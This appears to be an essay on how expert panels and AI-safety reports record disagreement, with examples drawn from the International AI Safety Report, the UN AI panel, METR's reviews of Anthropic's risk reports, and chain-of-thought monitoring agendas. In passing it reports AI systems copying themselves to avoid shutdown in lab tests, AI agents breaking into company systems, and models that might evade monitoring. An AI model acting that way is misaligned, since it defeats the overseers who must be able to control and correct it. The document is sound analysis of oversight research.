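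The five made some points that a mainstream panel could have accepted. For example, they complained that many climate models warm too fast, and the IPCC itself gave less weight to the hottest models in 2021. But they wrote alone, so readers of their report saw no majority view beside their own and could not tell how few climate scientists shared it. The department also asked for public comments only after the report was published and a regulator had begun using it. If the five had belonged to a larger panel, their colleagues could have answered each claim before publication, accepted the sound ones and printed the rest as the view of five members.

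### Four tests for a dissent

A panel can decide which objections deserve space without first deciding which are correct. Four tests would do most of the work.

Dissenters should disclose their names, employers and relevant funding. Dang wants signatures mainly to deter capture, but they also let readers see how many members dissented. If a member faces threats, the publisher could withhold their name but confirm that they sat on the panel.

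The objection should concern a specific claim. The *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)* of a US commission on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, required each dissenter to explain a vote against a particular recommendation in no more than one page. By this standard, the 1992 dissenters could have recorded their complaint about the definition of misconduct, but not their complaint about the "overall tone" of the academies' report. A page may be too short for a technical argument, but some limit on length stops one member from writing a rival report.

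Dissenters should also cite evidence that others can check. Applied too strictly, this test would exclude nearly everyone who makes long-term forecasts about AI, including those in the majority. A forecaster could meet the test by explaining the reasoning behind an estimate and naming an observation that would change the estimate.

Finally, the majority should publish an answer with the dissent. This is the test that the Energy Department's report failed most clearly. It named its authors, made specific claims and cited hundreds of studies, so a panel that applied only the first three tests could have let it through. Having to write an answer also puts pressure on the majority. Dang quotes Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who found that nothing improved the draft of a majority opinion as much as an impressive dissent. A panel that cannot answer an objection should probably change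 its finding.

Someone outside the majority should apply the tests, as the chair of the National Academies' review committee does for disputes about what a dissent may contain. A member whose objection fails them should get a chance to revise it.

An objection that passes should get a sentence in the summary, directly under the finding it disputes. For the ten-member panel, that sentence could read:

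> Three of the ten members reject this estimate. They put the chance at about 31%, because they expect dangerous systems to evade monitoring (statement and reply, page 40).

If the summary records that three members disagree and why, a minister who reads nothing else will still know about the dissent. Giving the number also reduces the risk of false balance. The full argument can go later in the report, much as the 2024 interim report on AI used an annex headed "Differing views".

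### Agreeing for different reasons

A panel's members can all sign a conclusion and still disagree about why it is true. When this happens on the US Supreme Court, judges write concurring opinions that accept the ruling but give different legal reasons. Dang uses the court as a model for scientific groups, though scientific panels seldom publish concurrences. The evaluator METR has in effect been writing concurrences to Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own AI models.

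In each review of Anthropic's risk reports, METR has agreed with the main conclusion but criticised the argument for it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed partly because the models' abilities were limited. METR (2026) accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several supporting claims weak. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR thought Anthropic was probably right that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but objected that the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

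The disagreement about reasons was sharpest over misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also judged the risk to be low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and little to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

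The two positions overlap. The online post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that limits on what the models can do covertly are also central to Anthropic's argument. The two sides differ in how reassured they would still be if those limits disappeared.

Invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough to cause one, misaligned, and able to get past the safeguards. A company puts the probabilities at 50%, 2% and 10%. A reviewer puts them at 1%, 20% and 50%. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so both can multiply them:

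Company: 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Reviewer: 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1%

Today, the company and the reviewer could both sign a statement that the risk is 0.1%. If the next model is certainly capable enough and nothing else changes, the company's estimate will double to 0.2%, while the reviewer's will rise to 10%. An official who had read only "both put the risk at 0.1%" would have no warning that the two estimates were about to diverge.

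METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The low risk could also end quickly. On the same day, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A summary that said only "METR agrees that the risk was low" would omit both points.

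Readers also need to know what a reviewer was free to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report when they wrote their October review, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during the company's checks. Without that statement, readers could not have known whether Anthropic's power over the review had affected the agreement it expressed.

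For the two November publications, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. In the assessment of research speed, METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know where evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning that relies on it. In October, Anthropic announced terms in *An update on independent evaluators* under which it can no longer veto METR's reports but can still require narrow redactions.

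A panel can discover such disagreements by asking every member who supports a finding to write down their main reason before anyone drafts the text. If all ten members think that today's AI systems cannot escape control, six because the systems are not capable enough and four because safeguards would stop them, the summary should give both numbers. A minister would then know to ask the six again when a more capable system comes out.

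## How the international AI reports have handled disagreement

The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report had a page where advisers could record objections. One adviser used it, and neither of the two full editions since has had one. The UN's scientific panel, which has a mandate to document disagreements, has not added such a page either.

### The 2024 annex

The interim report of May 2024 states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about AI's capabilities, its risks and ways to reduce them. An annex headed "Differing views" explains how advisers could object. Bengio, as chair, and the secretariat tried to bring the advisory panel to a consensus and showed its members a near-final draft. Members who still disagreed could have their views noted. The annex notes the views of only one of the panel's 32 members, Ciarán Seoighe of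 Science Foundation Ireland.

In the first note, Seoighe called the report's tone excessively negative. Seoighe warned that readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report. In the second note, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and to cover regulation as well as technical solutions. Seoighe also criticised the report for leaving out human rights assessments, which organisations can carry out before developing or deploying an AI system.

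Neither note deals with the rate of AI progress or the chance of loss of control, although the main text acknowledged that experts had no consensus on how likely the worst risks were. The annex gave only the advisory panel the option to object and did not mention the writers or the senior advisers. The senior advisers included both Stuart Russell, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who considers estimates of that risk too unreliable to guide policy. The annex also named each objector and their country. Several panel members worked for ministries, so an objection would have put them publicly at odds with a project their governments supported.

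The annex included no reply to Seoighe. The 2025 edition opened by stating that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, in most applications. That may have been a response to the complaint about tone, but no published reply confirms it. The request about human rights took longer to meet. The 2026 edition left human rights and other broad concerns to bodies such as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which then described human rights impact assessments as an established tool that could help reduce AI's risks and secure its benefits.

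### The later editions

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), repeated the statement that its contributors continued to disagree. But its contents list shows no annex of differing views, though Seoighe was still Ireland's nominee. Readers cannot tell whether every panel member was satisfied or whether members could no longer record objections. A sentence such as "We invited members to record differing views, and none did" could have made this clear.

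For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues considered reviewers' comments and used them "where appropriate". This arrangement spares the writers the line-by-line bargaining that IPCC authors face, but it provides no published place for rejected comments. The contents list again has no annex.

| Report | General statement about disagreement | Annex for individual objections | Whose views the disclaimer covers |
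|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Contributors "continue to disagree" | Yes, with two notes from Seoighe | The text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government |
| First full edition, January 2025 | The same | None | The same |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" | None | The text does not "necessarily" represent those views |
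| UN Panel, July 2026 | The Panel's task is to document consensus and disagreements | None | A broad consensus of the members, who need not endorse every point |

The disclaimers let people who disagree work on the same text without seeming to endorse all of it, but they also make it hard to know how much weight to give a sentence. Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and a reader cannot tell whether ninety of them believe a given finding or only the person who drafted it does.

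The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated advisers. The United States, which had a nominee in 2024 and 2025, is not among them. The list does not include a reason, so readers cannot tell whether the American government disagreed with the report's contents or stayed out for another reason.

### Two camps on loss of control

In the 2026 edition's eight pages on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues describe the opposing camps in two inconsistent ways. In the opening box, some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given its potential severity. In the main text, the camps disagree about whether outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. An expert who considers loss of control likely but human extinction implausible would therefore belong to the worried camp in the box and the sceptical camp in the main text.

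The positions in the box can overlap. An expert who puts the chance of loss of control at 1% could call it implausible and still think it deserves attention.

The writers cited six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it isn't, but they did not count how many experts hold each view. The number of citations depends on which works the writers chose and on who publishes about the subject, and researchers who consider a risk imaginary have little reason to write papers about it. A hurried reader might mistake the citations for a 60–40 split among experts.

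The report's explanation of why experts disagree is more useful. According to Bengio and colleagues, experts have different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, whether the systems will tend to use those abilities harmfully, and where people will deploy them. The report has a subsection on each of these, but it doesn't set out what each camp believes about them. The two sceptical arguments it gives are about capabilities and monitoring, not about whether AI systems will have harmful tendencies. The report describes that question as an open problem, and readers cannot tell whether the camps disagree about it or are equally unsure.

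The report did better with a dispute about how fast companies will adopt AI. Some experts expect adoption to speed up once companies see others becoming more productive, while others argue that organisations and regulators need years to adapt however good the technology is. Bengio and colleagues add that policies designed for fast adoption could be premature, while policies that assume slow adoption could be too weak. This passage doesn't count the experts on each side either, but an official can learn from it why they disagree and what could happen if a policy assumes the wrong speed.

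The team could easily have polled its own members on loss of control. Its senior advisers included Russell, Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton, who has also warned of extinction, and its writers included Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor. A poll would have shown how the contributors were divided, though it would not have measured opinion among AI researchers as a whole.

### Numbers for some questions and not others

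Bengio wrote in the foreword that the 2026 edition used new forecasts and scenarios to give policymakers a better idea of the range of possible outcomes. One forecast concerned whether AI could speed up AI research so much that progress equal to that between 2018 and 2024 would take two years. In a pilot study, the median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

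An official can see from these two numbers that both groups think such a speed-up is unlikely but possible, and that the specialists consider it two and a half times as likely. The report also says that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, but it doesn't make clear whose estimates rose. This gives officials an event to watch for. The report omits the number of forecasters and the spread of their answers, so the medians could hide a split within each group.

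For AI capabilities in 2030, the report used four scenarios that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had developed.

- **Progress stalls.** AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they are unreliable and need a lot of help.
- **Progress slows.** They are useful assistants that can use a computer and complete longer tasks, but they are poor at learning new skills.
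- **Progress continues.** They complete many professional tasks that take people a month.
- **Progress accelerates.** They match or surpass people at mental work.

Each scenario comes with a possible cause and a historical parallel. One parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and say experts have little consensus on which is most likely, but they give no probabilities. A government could reasonably prepare for all four, but it would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

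Probabilities would also have let readers revise their expectations as evidence came in. The figures in the table below are invented. The second column shows the probability contributors might have given each scenario in February 2026, and the third shows how likely the rapid progress that followed would have been under each scenario.

| Scenario | Probability in February | Chance of such rapid progress if the scenario is true | Revised probability |
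|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 15% | 2% | 1% |
| Slows | 30% | 10% | 9% |
| Continues | 35% | 40% | 42% |
| Accelerates | 20% | 80% | 48% |

Each value in the last column is the product of the second and third columns for that scenario, divided by the sum of all four products. Someone who knew only that all four scenarios were plausible could not have done this calculation.

### How the 2026 edition has aged

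The numerical forecasts went out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported that experts saw a 50% chance of AI solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By mid-2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best score on the test's first three tiers was 88%. Those tiers may not exactly match the problems in the forecast, but they include harder ones, so AI almost certainly reached the level expected for 2030 about four years early.

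The report's projection for software tasks was also too slow. At the time, AI agents could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people about 30 minutes, and the length of those tasks had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, agents would have reached three-hour tasks in about 18 months. Bengio and colleagues expected tasks of several hours by 2027 or 2028, but METR measured just over three hours in spring 2026.

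The question about research speed remains open. The UN Panel's report includes Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by 15.3 points a year since. The forecasters' threshold of three times the earlier rate would be about 24 points a year, so by this rough measure the whole field had not reached it. If the field doubled its pace from the current rate, as METR estimated that Anthropic's models had done on well-specified tasks, the index would rise by about 30 points a year.

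A wrong forecast is still useful because it shows officials how much experts underestimated AI progress. The vaguer statements still hold only because hardly anything could have contradicted them. It is still true, for example, that progress may slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, and that some experts find extinction plausible while others do not.

The report also stated without qualification that existing AI systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control, that they could not work alone for long enough to cause it, and that researchers had seen them persist, for example by copying themselves to avoid shutdown, only in certain laboratory settings. Within months, AI agents broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. People stopped them, so the incident does not refute the claim that existing systems could not cause an irreversible loss of control. METR's October review also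 found that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mostly because of their limited capabilities. But a minister reading the report in August would have seen "current" used for systems that companies had already replaced. The report could have prevented this by naming the newest model tested and the date of the test.

Bengio had dealt openly with a similar problem in the 2025 edition. OpenAI announced much better test results for its model o3 after the writing ended on 5 December 2024 but before the report came out in January. In a note at the front, Bengio wrote that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach. If the contributors had recorded their forecasts beforehand, readers could also have seen which of them had expected that result.

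### The UN Panel's report

The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 states that the risk of losing control grows significantly as AI systems gain more freedom to act, and that existing oversight cannot adequately manage it. It mentions no opposing view. Bengio co-chairs the Panel, and five months earlier his other report had described opinion on loss of control as greatly divided. The Panel's 40 members may all believe the *Preliminary Report*'s claims. If so, it should have said that they were unanimous and that some experts outside the Panel disagree.

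The report lists seven evidence gaps, which it calls examples, instead of listing disputes. The gaps cover productivity, jobs, biological and chemical weapons, the environment, supply chains, the effectiveness of governance, and effects on individuals and societies, but not loss of control. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the report's openness about weak evidence as "a responsible scientific attitude". A list of gaps is a good way to report shared uncertainty, but it suggests that better data is all anyone needs, even when experts have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data.

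The Panel did document disagreement in a few places. It noted that experts disagree about whether AI interfered in some recent elections, and its chapter on the economy compares very different forecasts. The low forecasts have AI raising productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years, while others have it making economies 5% to 7% larger over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply.

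The Panel's best explanation of a disagreement is in a footnote to that chapter. Researchers asked economists, AI specialists, policy professionals and superforecasters to predict productivity growth in the United States, both in general and on the assumption that AI would progress at a particular speed. If they had disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, their answers should have moved much closer together once they all assumed the same speed. In fact, most of the disagreement remained. They were divided over how labour markets would absorb AI, so a government that wants to settle the dispute should collect labour-market data before it commissions more forecasts of AI progress. (The Panel is less careful with the headline figure, a median of about 1.2% a year by 2030. The main text calls this AI's contribution to productivity, while the footnote calls it total productivity growth,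 which would include growth from other sources.)

At a press conference on 1 July, Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, described how the Panel reached agreement. According to the United Nations transcript, she said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on".

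That description is hard to reconcile with the report's disclaimer. If every member agreed with everything in the report, the Panel would not need to state that nobody has to endorse every point. The disclaimer also affirms the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". If the report is a floor, some members are more worried than it suggests, but readers do not learn how many or about what. Critics of the IPCC's 2007 report made the same complaint about ice sheets.

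### Criticism of the Panel's independence

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the Panel had not shown how it would stay independent of governments and industry. UN member states appoint the Panel's members, and its reports have to be ready for political meetings. The Panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much they gave or on what conditions. It also published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues said this was not evidence of outside control, but that readers should not have to take the Panel's independence on trust.

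They also objected that the Panel had presented a "smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate to document disagreements. They asked it to publish how it makes decisions when members disagree, what counts as a consensus and what happens to minority positions. They also asked it to set out competing views with the evidence for each, and to use calibrated language.

Tucker and colleagues make a stronger case about disagreement than about some aspects of independence. They wrote that the report did not address independence from governments or industry, but it has a short section on the subject. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Editors answer to the Panel on content, and the Panel had full discretion over what to include. Tucker and colleagues also misquoted the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point",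 which would mean that nobody agrees with the whole report. The actual wording allows for the possibility that all 40 members do. But the Panel's assurances do not cover what happens when 35 members accept a finding and five reject it.

At the launch, Bengio and Ressa explained why the report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa argued that a report without them was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. This is a good argument against telling governments what to do, but it does not apply to reporting how many members hold each view, because a count of scientific opinions is not a recommendation.

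The United Nations (2026) expects the Panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. Before then, the Panel plans to consult more outside experts, publish short briefs on particular subjects and take account of what governments discussed in Geneva. These plans do not include a procedure for recording dissent, but the Panel could still adopt one. Its members serve three-year terms, so it could ask all 40 the same questions in 2027 and 2028 and report who changed their minds and why.

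### Rewriting the passage on loss of control

The example below shows how the 2026 passage on loss of control could read if the team had first polled its contributors. The bold letters stand for figures the poll would have supplied. The definition, the reasons and the test results come from the 2026 edition, but Bengio and colleagues did not present the last two reasons as the worried camp's arguments.

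> Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. We asked all **N** people who wrote or advised on this report how likely this is by the end of 2035. **R** gave a number and **D** declined. Of those who gave one, **A** put the chance below 1%, **B** between 1% and 10%, and **C** above 10%. People with low estimates mainly argued that AI systems will not develop the necessary capabilities (**E** people) or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time (**F**). People with high estimates mainly argued that developers cannot reliably control which goals an AI system acquires (**G**) or that competition will lead companies to neglect safeguards (**H**). In tests published by late 2025, AI agents could not work alone for long periods or reliably copy themselves to new computers. **J** contributors consider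 this evidence strong. If an independent evaluator found that AI agents could do both outside the laboratory, the contributors' median estimate would rise from **K**% to **L**%.

The table shows how the team could collect the missing figures.

| Figures | What to ask each contributor | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| N, R, D | How likely is loss of control, as defined here, by the end of 2035? | Collect the answers privately before anyone drafts the text, and let people decline |
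| A, B, C | Nothing more | Choose the three bands before seeing the answers |
| E, F, G, H | What is the main reason for your estimate? | Let contributors check how the writers have classified their reasons |
| J | How strong is the evidence about existing AI systems? | Keep this separate from how likely loss of control is |
| K, L | What would your estimate be if an evaluator made this finding, and if it didn't? How likely is the finding? | The two future estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, should average out to the present one |

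The team should report the answers from writers, senior advisers and government nominees separately, because the chair chooses some of these people and governments choose others. It should say that the figures describe the report's contributors, not AI experts in general. It could add the medians from the 2022 persuasion tournament as an outside view, as long as it explained that those forecasts were about extinction by 2100.

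The letters could be reassuring. If 90 of 100 contributors put the chance below 1%, the phrases "some experts" and "others" exaggerated how divided the contributors were. If 60 put it above 10%, the same phrases made the majority's fear look like one opinion among several.

### Reasons for the present practice

Short deadlines excuse much of what these reports leave out. The interim report took about six months. The UN Panel first met in March 2026 and had to publish by July, and Ressa said that its members, most of whom had never worked together, wrote the report in about a month and a half. That was too little time for a full elicitation with workshops and several rounds. But the Panel did hold a three-day meeting in person, which took 40 people a total of about 960 working hours. A 20-minute private questionnaire for each member would have taken about 13 hours in total.

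Diplomacy is a more serious obstacle. The International AI Safety Report depends on nominees from rival countries, including China and, until 2025, the United States. If a report showed that members from one group of countries were much less worried than the rest, the disagreement could quickly become a dispute between governments. Members might also face pressure at home over their estimates. Counts should therefore be anonymous and not broken down by country. Contributors could still sign objections, as Seoighe did.

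Some contributors would also refuse on principle to put a number on loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, could reasonably object if a poll forced them to give one. The rewritten passage counts people who decline, so their position appears as one of the views. A report that gives no numbers effectively adopts their position without telling readers that it is disputed.

The summary would need only one sentence on this disagreement: "Of the **R** contributors who gave an estimate, **A** put the chance of losing control of AI by 2035 below 1% and **C** put it above 10%." That is shorter than the explanation of the two camps in the 2026 edition's opening box. The rewritten passage is longer than the original paragraph, but most of it could stay in the chapter. This answers the last defence of the original, which is that officials have little time and may find a paragraph full of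 figures harder to read than two sentences about "some experts" and "others".

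## How multi-author alignment agendas can record disagreement

Researchers who want to change what their field works on can write an alignment agenda, invite colleagues to sign it and publish it within months, without a government commission. Readers often take a long list of well-known names as a sign that experts agree, but the list does not show how much of the agenda the signatories agree on.

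### What a signature shows

Bommasani explains that governments and organisations nominate candidates to write IPCC reports, and a bureau of experts selects among them for expertise, region, gender and discipline. People who doubt the majority view can therefore end up on the writing team. The organisers of an alignment agenda, by contrast, can invite whomever they like, and anyone who considers the proposed research hopeless can decline. If 41 people sign, readers cannot tell whether the organisers asked 45 people or 400.

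Researchers can dissent from a paper by declining to sign it, but outsiders can count the refusals only if they know who could have signed. In 2008 a physics collaboration at Fermilab posted a paper on possible signs of unknown particles, and nearly a third of the collaboration's roughly 600 members refused to sign it. The philosophers Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017) mention the case in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers* as an accepted way to dissent. Outsiders could count those refusals because the collaboration had a fixed membership. An alignment agenda has no fixed membership, so its organisers would have to publish the number of people who declined.

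Agendas also recommend work, whereas assessments describe what experts know. A researcher who gives a method a 10% chance of success and one who gives it 80% can both sign a call to fund it. Their signatures show they think the work is worth trying, but a funder could easily read them as a forecast that the method will succeed.

### Four agendas and their signatories

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 obstacles to making language models safe and poses more than 200 research questions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) is narrower. Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and the paper recommends research on automated monitors that read this text and flag signs of intended misbehaviour.

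The other two agendas came out of conferences that Singapore hosted. A committee of eight drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), and more than 100 participants from 11 countries could comment on it. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed a similar process with participants from 13 countries. Its lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. The organisers call this edition a complement to the International AI Safety Report, and it draws on that report's proposals. Bengio sat on both Singapore committees, so the report and the agendas are not independent evidence of what experts think.

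None of the four papers makes clear what a signatory agreed to. Anwar and colleagues marked 14 of their 42 authors as major contributors and 16 as advisers, which shows who did the work but not who believes which parts. Korbak and colleagues identified two first authors and three senior authors and put the other 36 in two alphabetical groups without explaining how the groups differ. They also listed four "expert endorsers", including Geoffrey Hinton, but did not define endorsement. They state in a disclaimer that the paper represents "the views of the individual authors" and not necessarily those of their institutions. Taken literally, this means all 41 authors hold every view in the paper.

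The 2025 Singapore Consensus had a similar disclaimer that contributors expressed views "in their individual capacities". Both disclaimers protect employers, but neither addresses disagreement among the signatories. The Singapore list included OpenAI employees and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to superintelligence development. People with such different views can agree that a research topic is valuable. But an article by the Singaporean hosts on the OECD's AI website, *Strengthening global AI Safety*, presented the text as the "shared priorities of over 100 AI experts".

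The agendas contain no votes or rankings. Anwar and colleagues selected challenges that were "imminent, and relatively undisputed". The 2026 Singapore Consensus groups priorities under seven policy areas and describes these priorities as the directions that experts judged most urgent. It reports "a high level of expert agreement" without a figure. One priority is to use AI systems that do not act on their own as guardrails for those that do. This is the approach of LawZero, an organisation that Bengio founded. He and LawZero's Sam Ramadori both contributed to the Consensus. The idea may deserve to be a priority, but readers cannot tell whether five contributors or ninety would have chosen it.

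Disputes among the authors are just as hard to find. Anwar and colleagues turned several contested policies into research questions, such as "Should governing bodies aim to moderate the pace of progress in AI?" Supporters and opponents of a slowdown can agree to ask that question. Elsewhere, they complained that academics lack consensus on AI risk and are therefore "unable to speak with one voice". Anwar and colleagues could have begun to document that lack of consensus by polling themselves.

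Korbak and colleagues came closest to showing a dispute. They considered whether companies should let users see a model's chain of thought. Users could then report problems, but companies might feel pressure to train the reasoning to look harmless, which could make it less informative. The authors made no recommendation "either way". This is more candid than leaving the subject out, but readers can't tell whether 20 authors were for disclosure and 21 against it, or all 41 were undecided.

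The Singapore Consensus sets a good example on definitions. It acknowledges that researchers use key terms in incompatible ways, provides a glossary for its own text and does not claim that its definitions are better than others.

### Whether co-authors need to agree

Readers may assume that every author stands behind every claim in a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors encourages this assumption by asking group authors to have full confidence in one another's work. Bright and colleagues consider unanimity unrealistic for large teams. They distinguish what a group believes from what it should print. They argue that a paper should assert a claim if most of its authors accept it after discussion, which would allow people to sign papers containing claims they reject.

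Bright and colleagues base the majority rule on norms that scientists already profess. Scientists are supposed to judge arguments without regard to who makes them, so every author gets one vote, including any undergraduates. Experts get no extra votes, because they should be able to persuade their colleagues or earn their trust during the discussion. In a paper by two authors, a majority means both of them. Their example is a famous 1979 paper on evolution by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Lewontin later said that he did not fully agree with its more polemical parts and that Gould had written most of it, so under the majority rule Gould should have published it alone.

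Bright and colleagues suggest that co-authors could vote on a list of a draft's central claims and edit the paper to match. With 41 authors, a claim could then appear with 21 in favour and 20 against. Readers would see the same sentence in a paper that followed the medical editors' rule, where all 41 would be in favour. An agenda could print the vote counts to show readers how much support each claim had.

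Co-authors can also accept a claim for different reasons. In *Do Collaborators in Science Need to Agree?* (2019), Dang argues that this can be valuable. A group can be justified in making a claim even if its members disagree about the reasons, as long as that disagreement is itself justified. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring models' reasoning might work. Models may be unable to do some difficult tasks without writing out their reasoning, and they may tend to write it out even when they don't need to. If models lost the habit of writing out easy reasoning, only authors who rely on the first reason could keep supporting the research. A group with both kinds of author is less likely to be wrong all at once, but readers benefit only if they know how many authors rely on each reason.

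Dang and Bright argued in a 2021 paper, described in Psychiatry at the Margins' *Scientific Method and Scientific Madness*, that scientists may properly publish main results they do not believe. That seems reasonable for a conjecture addressed to colleagues who will test it, but it is harder to defend for a recommendation to a funder or a government, which may spend money because of whose names are on it.

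### Three authors and a contradiction

Majority voting can also produce a paper that contradicts itself. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are writing an agenda on chain-of-thought monitoring. They agree that developers can rely on monitoring to catch the most serious harms if and only if two conditions hold: models must need to write out their reasoning to cause such harms, and monitors must be able to understand what the models write.

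| Statement | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models will need to write out their reasoning to cause the most serious harms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monitors will be able to understand that reasoning | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developers can rely on monitoring to catch the most serious harms | Yes | No | No | No |

Each of the three holds consistent views. Ben and Cleo each reject a different condition and therefore reject the conclusion. But if the paper reports the majority view on each line, it will contradict itself by accepting both conditions and rejecting the conclusion that follows from them.

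The three authors could vote only on the conditions and deduce the conclusion, but the paper would then tell developers to rely on monitoring when two of the three advise against it. They could vote only on the conclusion, but would then have to drop a condition that two of them accept. Leaving the conclusion out doesn't help much, because readers who accept both conditions will draw it themselves.

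A better voting rule would not solve the problem either. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can always give a consistent answer on every statement while counting all authors equally and treating all statements alike. Raising the required majority is not enough. If ten authors each reject a different one of an argument's ten premises, every premise has 90% support, yet nobody accepts the conclusion. Alignment agendas often rest on long chains of assumptions, so their authors should check support for the conclusion as well as for each premise.

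Bright and colleagues would let a group publish only if the majority's answers are consistent and include whatever follows from them. Ada, Ben and Cleo would have to continue their discussion or give up the paper. That seems too strict, because their disagreement is itself useful to a developer. They can avoid the contradiction by reporting who holds which view:

> Ada and Ben expect that models will need to write out their reasoning to cause the most serious harms. Ada and Cleo expect monitors to understand that reasoning. Only Ada expects both, so two of the three authors advise developers not to rely on monitoring to catch these harms. All three recommend more research on both questions.

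All three can sign this text because each sentence is true whichever of them turns out to be right about AI. It also gives a funder two separate claims to test. A majority would favor relying on monitoring if a result convinced Ben that monitors will understand the reasoning, or convinced Cleo that models will need to write it out.

Using probabilities would also remove the contradiction. Suppose each "yes" on the first two lines stands for 80% and each "no" for 30%, and the two conditions are independent. Ada then gives the conclusion 64% (0.8 × 0.8), while Ben and Cleo each give it 24% (0.8 × 0.3). The group averages 63% for each condition and 37% for the conclusion. These figures are consistent with each other, as simple averages of consistent probabilities always are. But a reader who saw only the averages would not learn that Ben and Cleo have different doubts.

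### Ways to show disagreement, and their costs

The most direct remedy is a per-claim endorsement table. Each author marks every important claim "agree", "disagree" or "no view", and the paper prints the totals. At half a minute per claim, 20 claims would take each of 41 authors ten minutes, or about seven hours altogether. The "no view" option matters because few people are expert in everything a broad agenda covers. If 30 of the 41 had no view on a claim, readers would know that the long author list adds little support to it.

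Some signatories could find it awkward to be candid. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had 22 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic among its authors, and its recommendations were addressed to companies like these. The main recommendation is that developers "consider" how their decisions affect monitorability, which a company could do without changing its plans. A vote on a stricter version might have shown whether company employees and outside researchers disagreed. Employees might not vote freely under their own names, so the organisers could collect the votes privately and publish one total for company staff and another for everyone else.

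Contributor notes take almost no effort to write, and they can show who wrote each section, who only commented, and how many people declined to sign. But they do not record agreement, since an adviser may reject a section and its writer may have drafted it on the group's behalf. They are most useful as an addition to the table.

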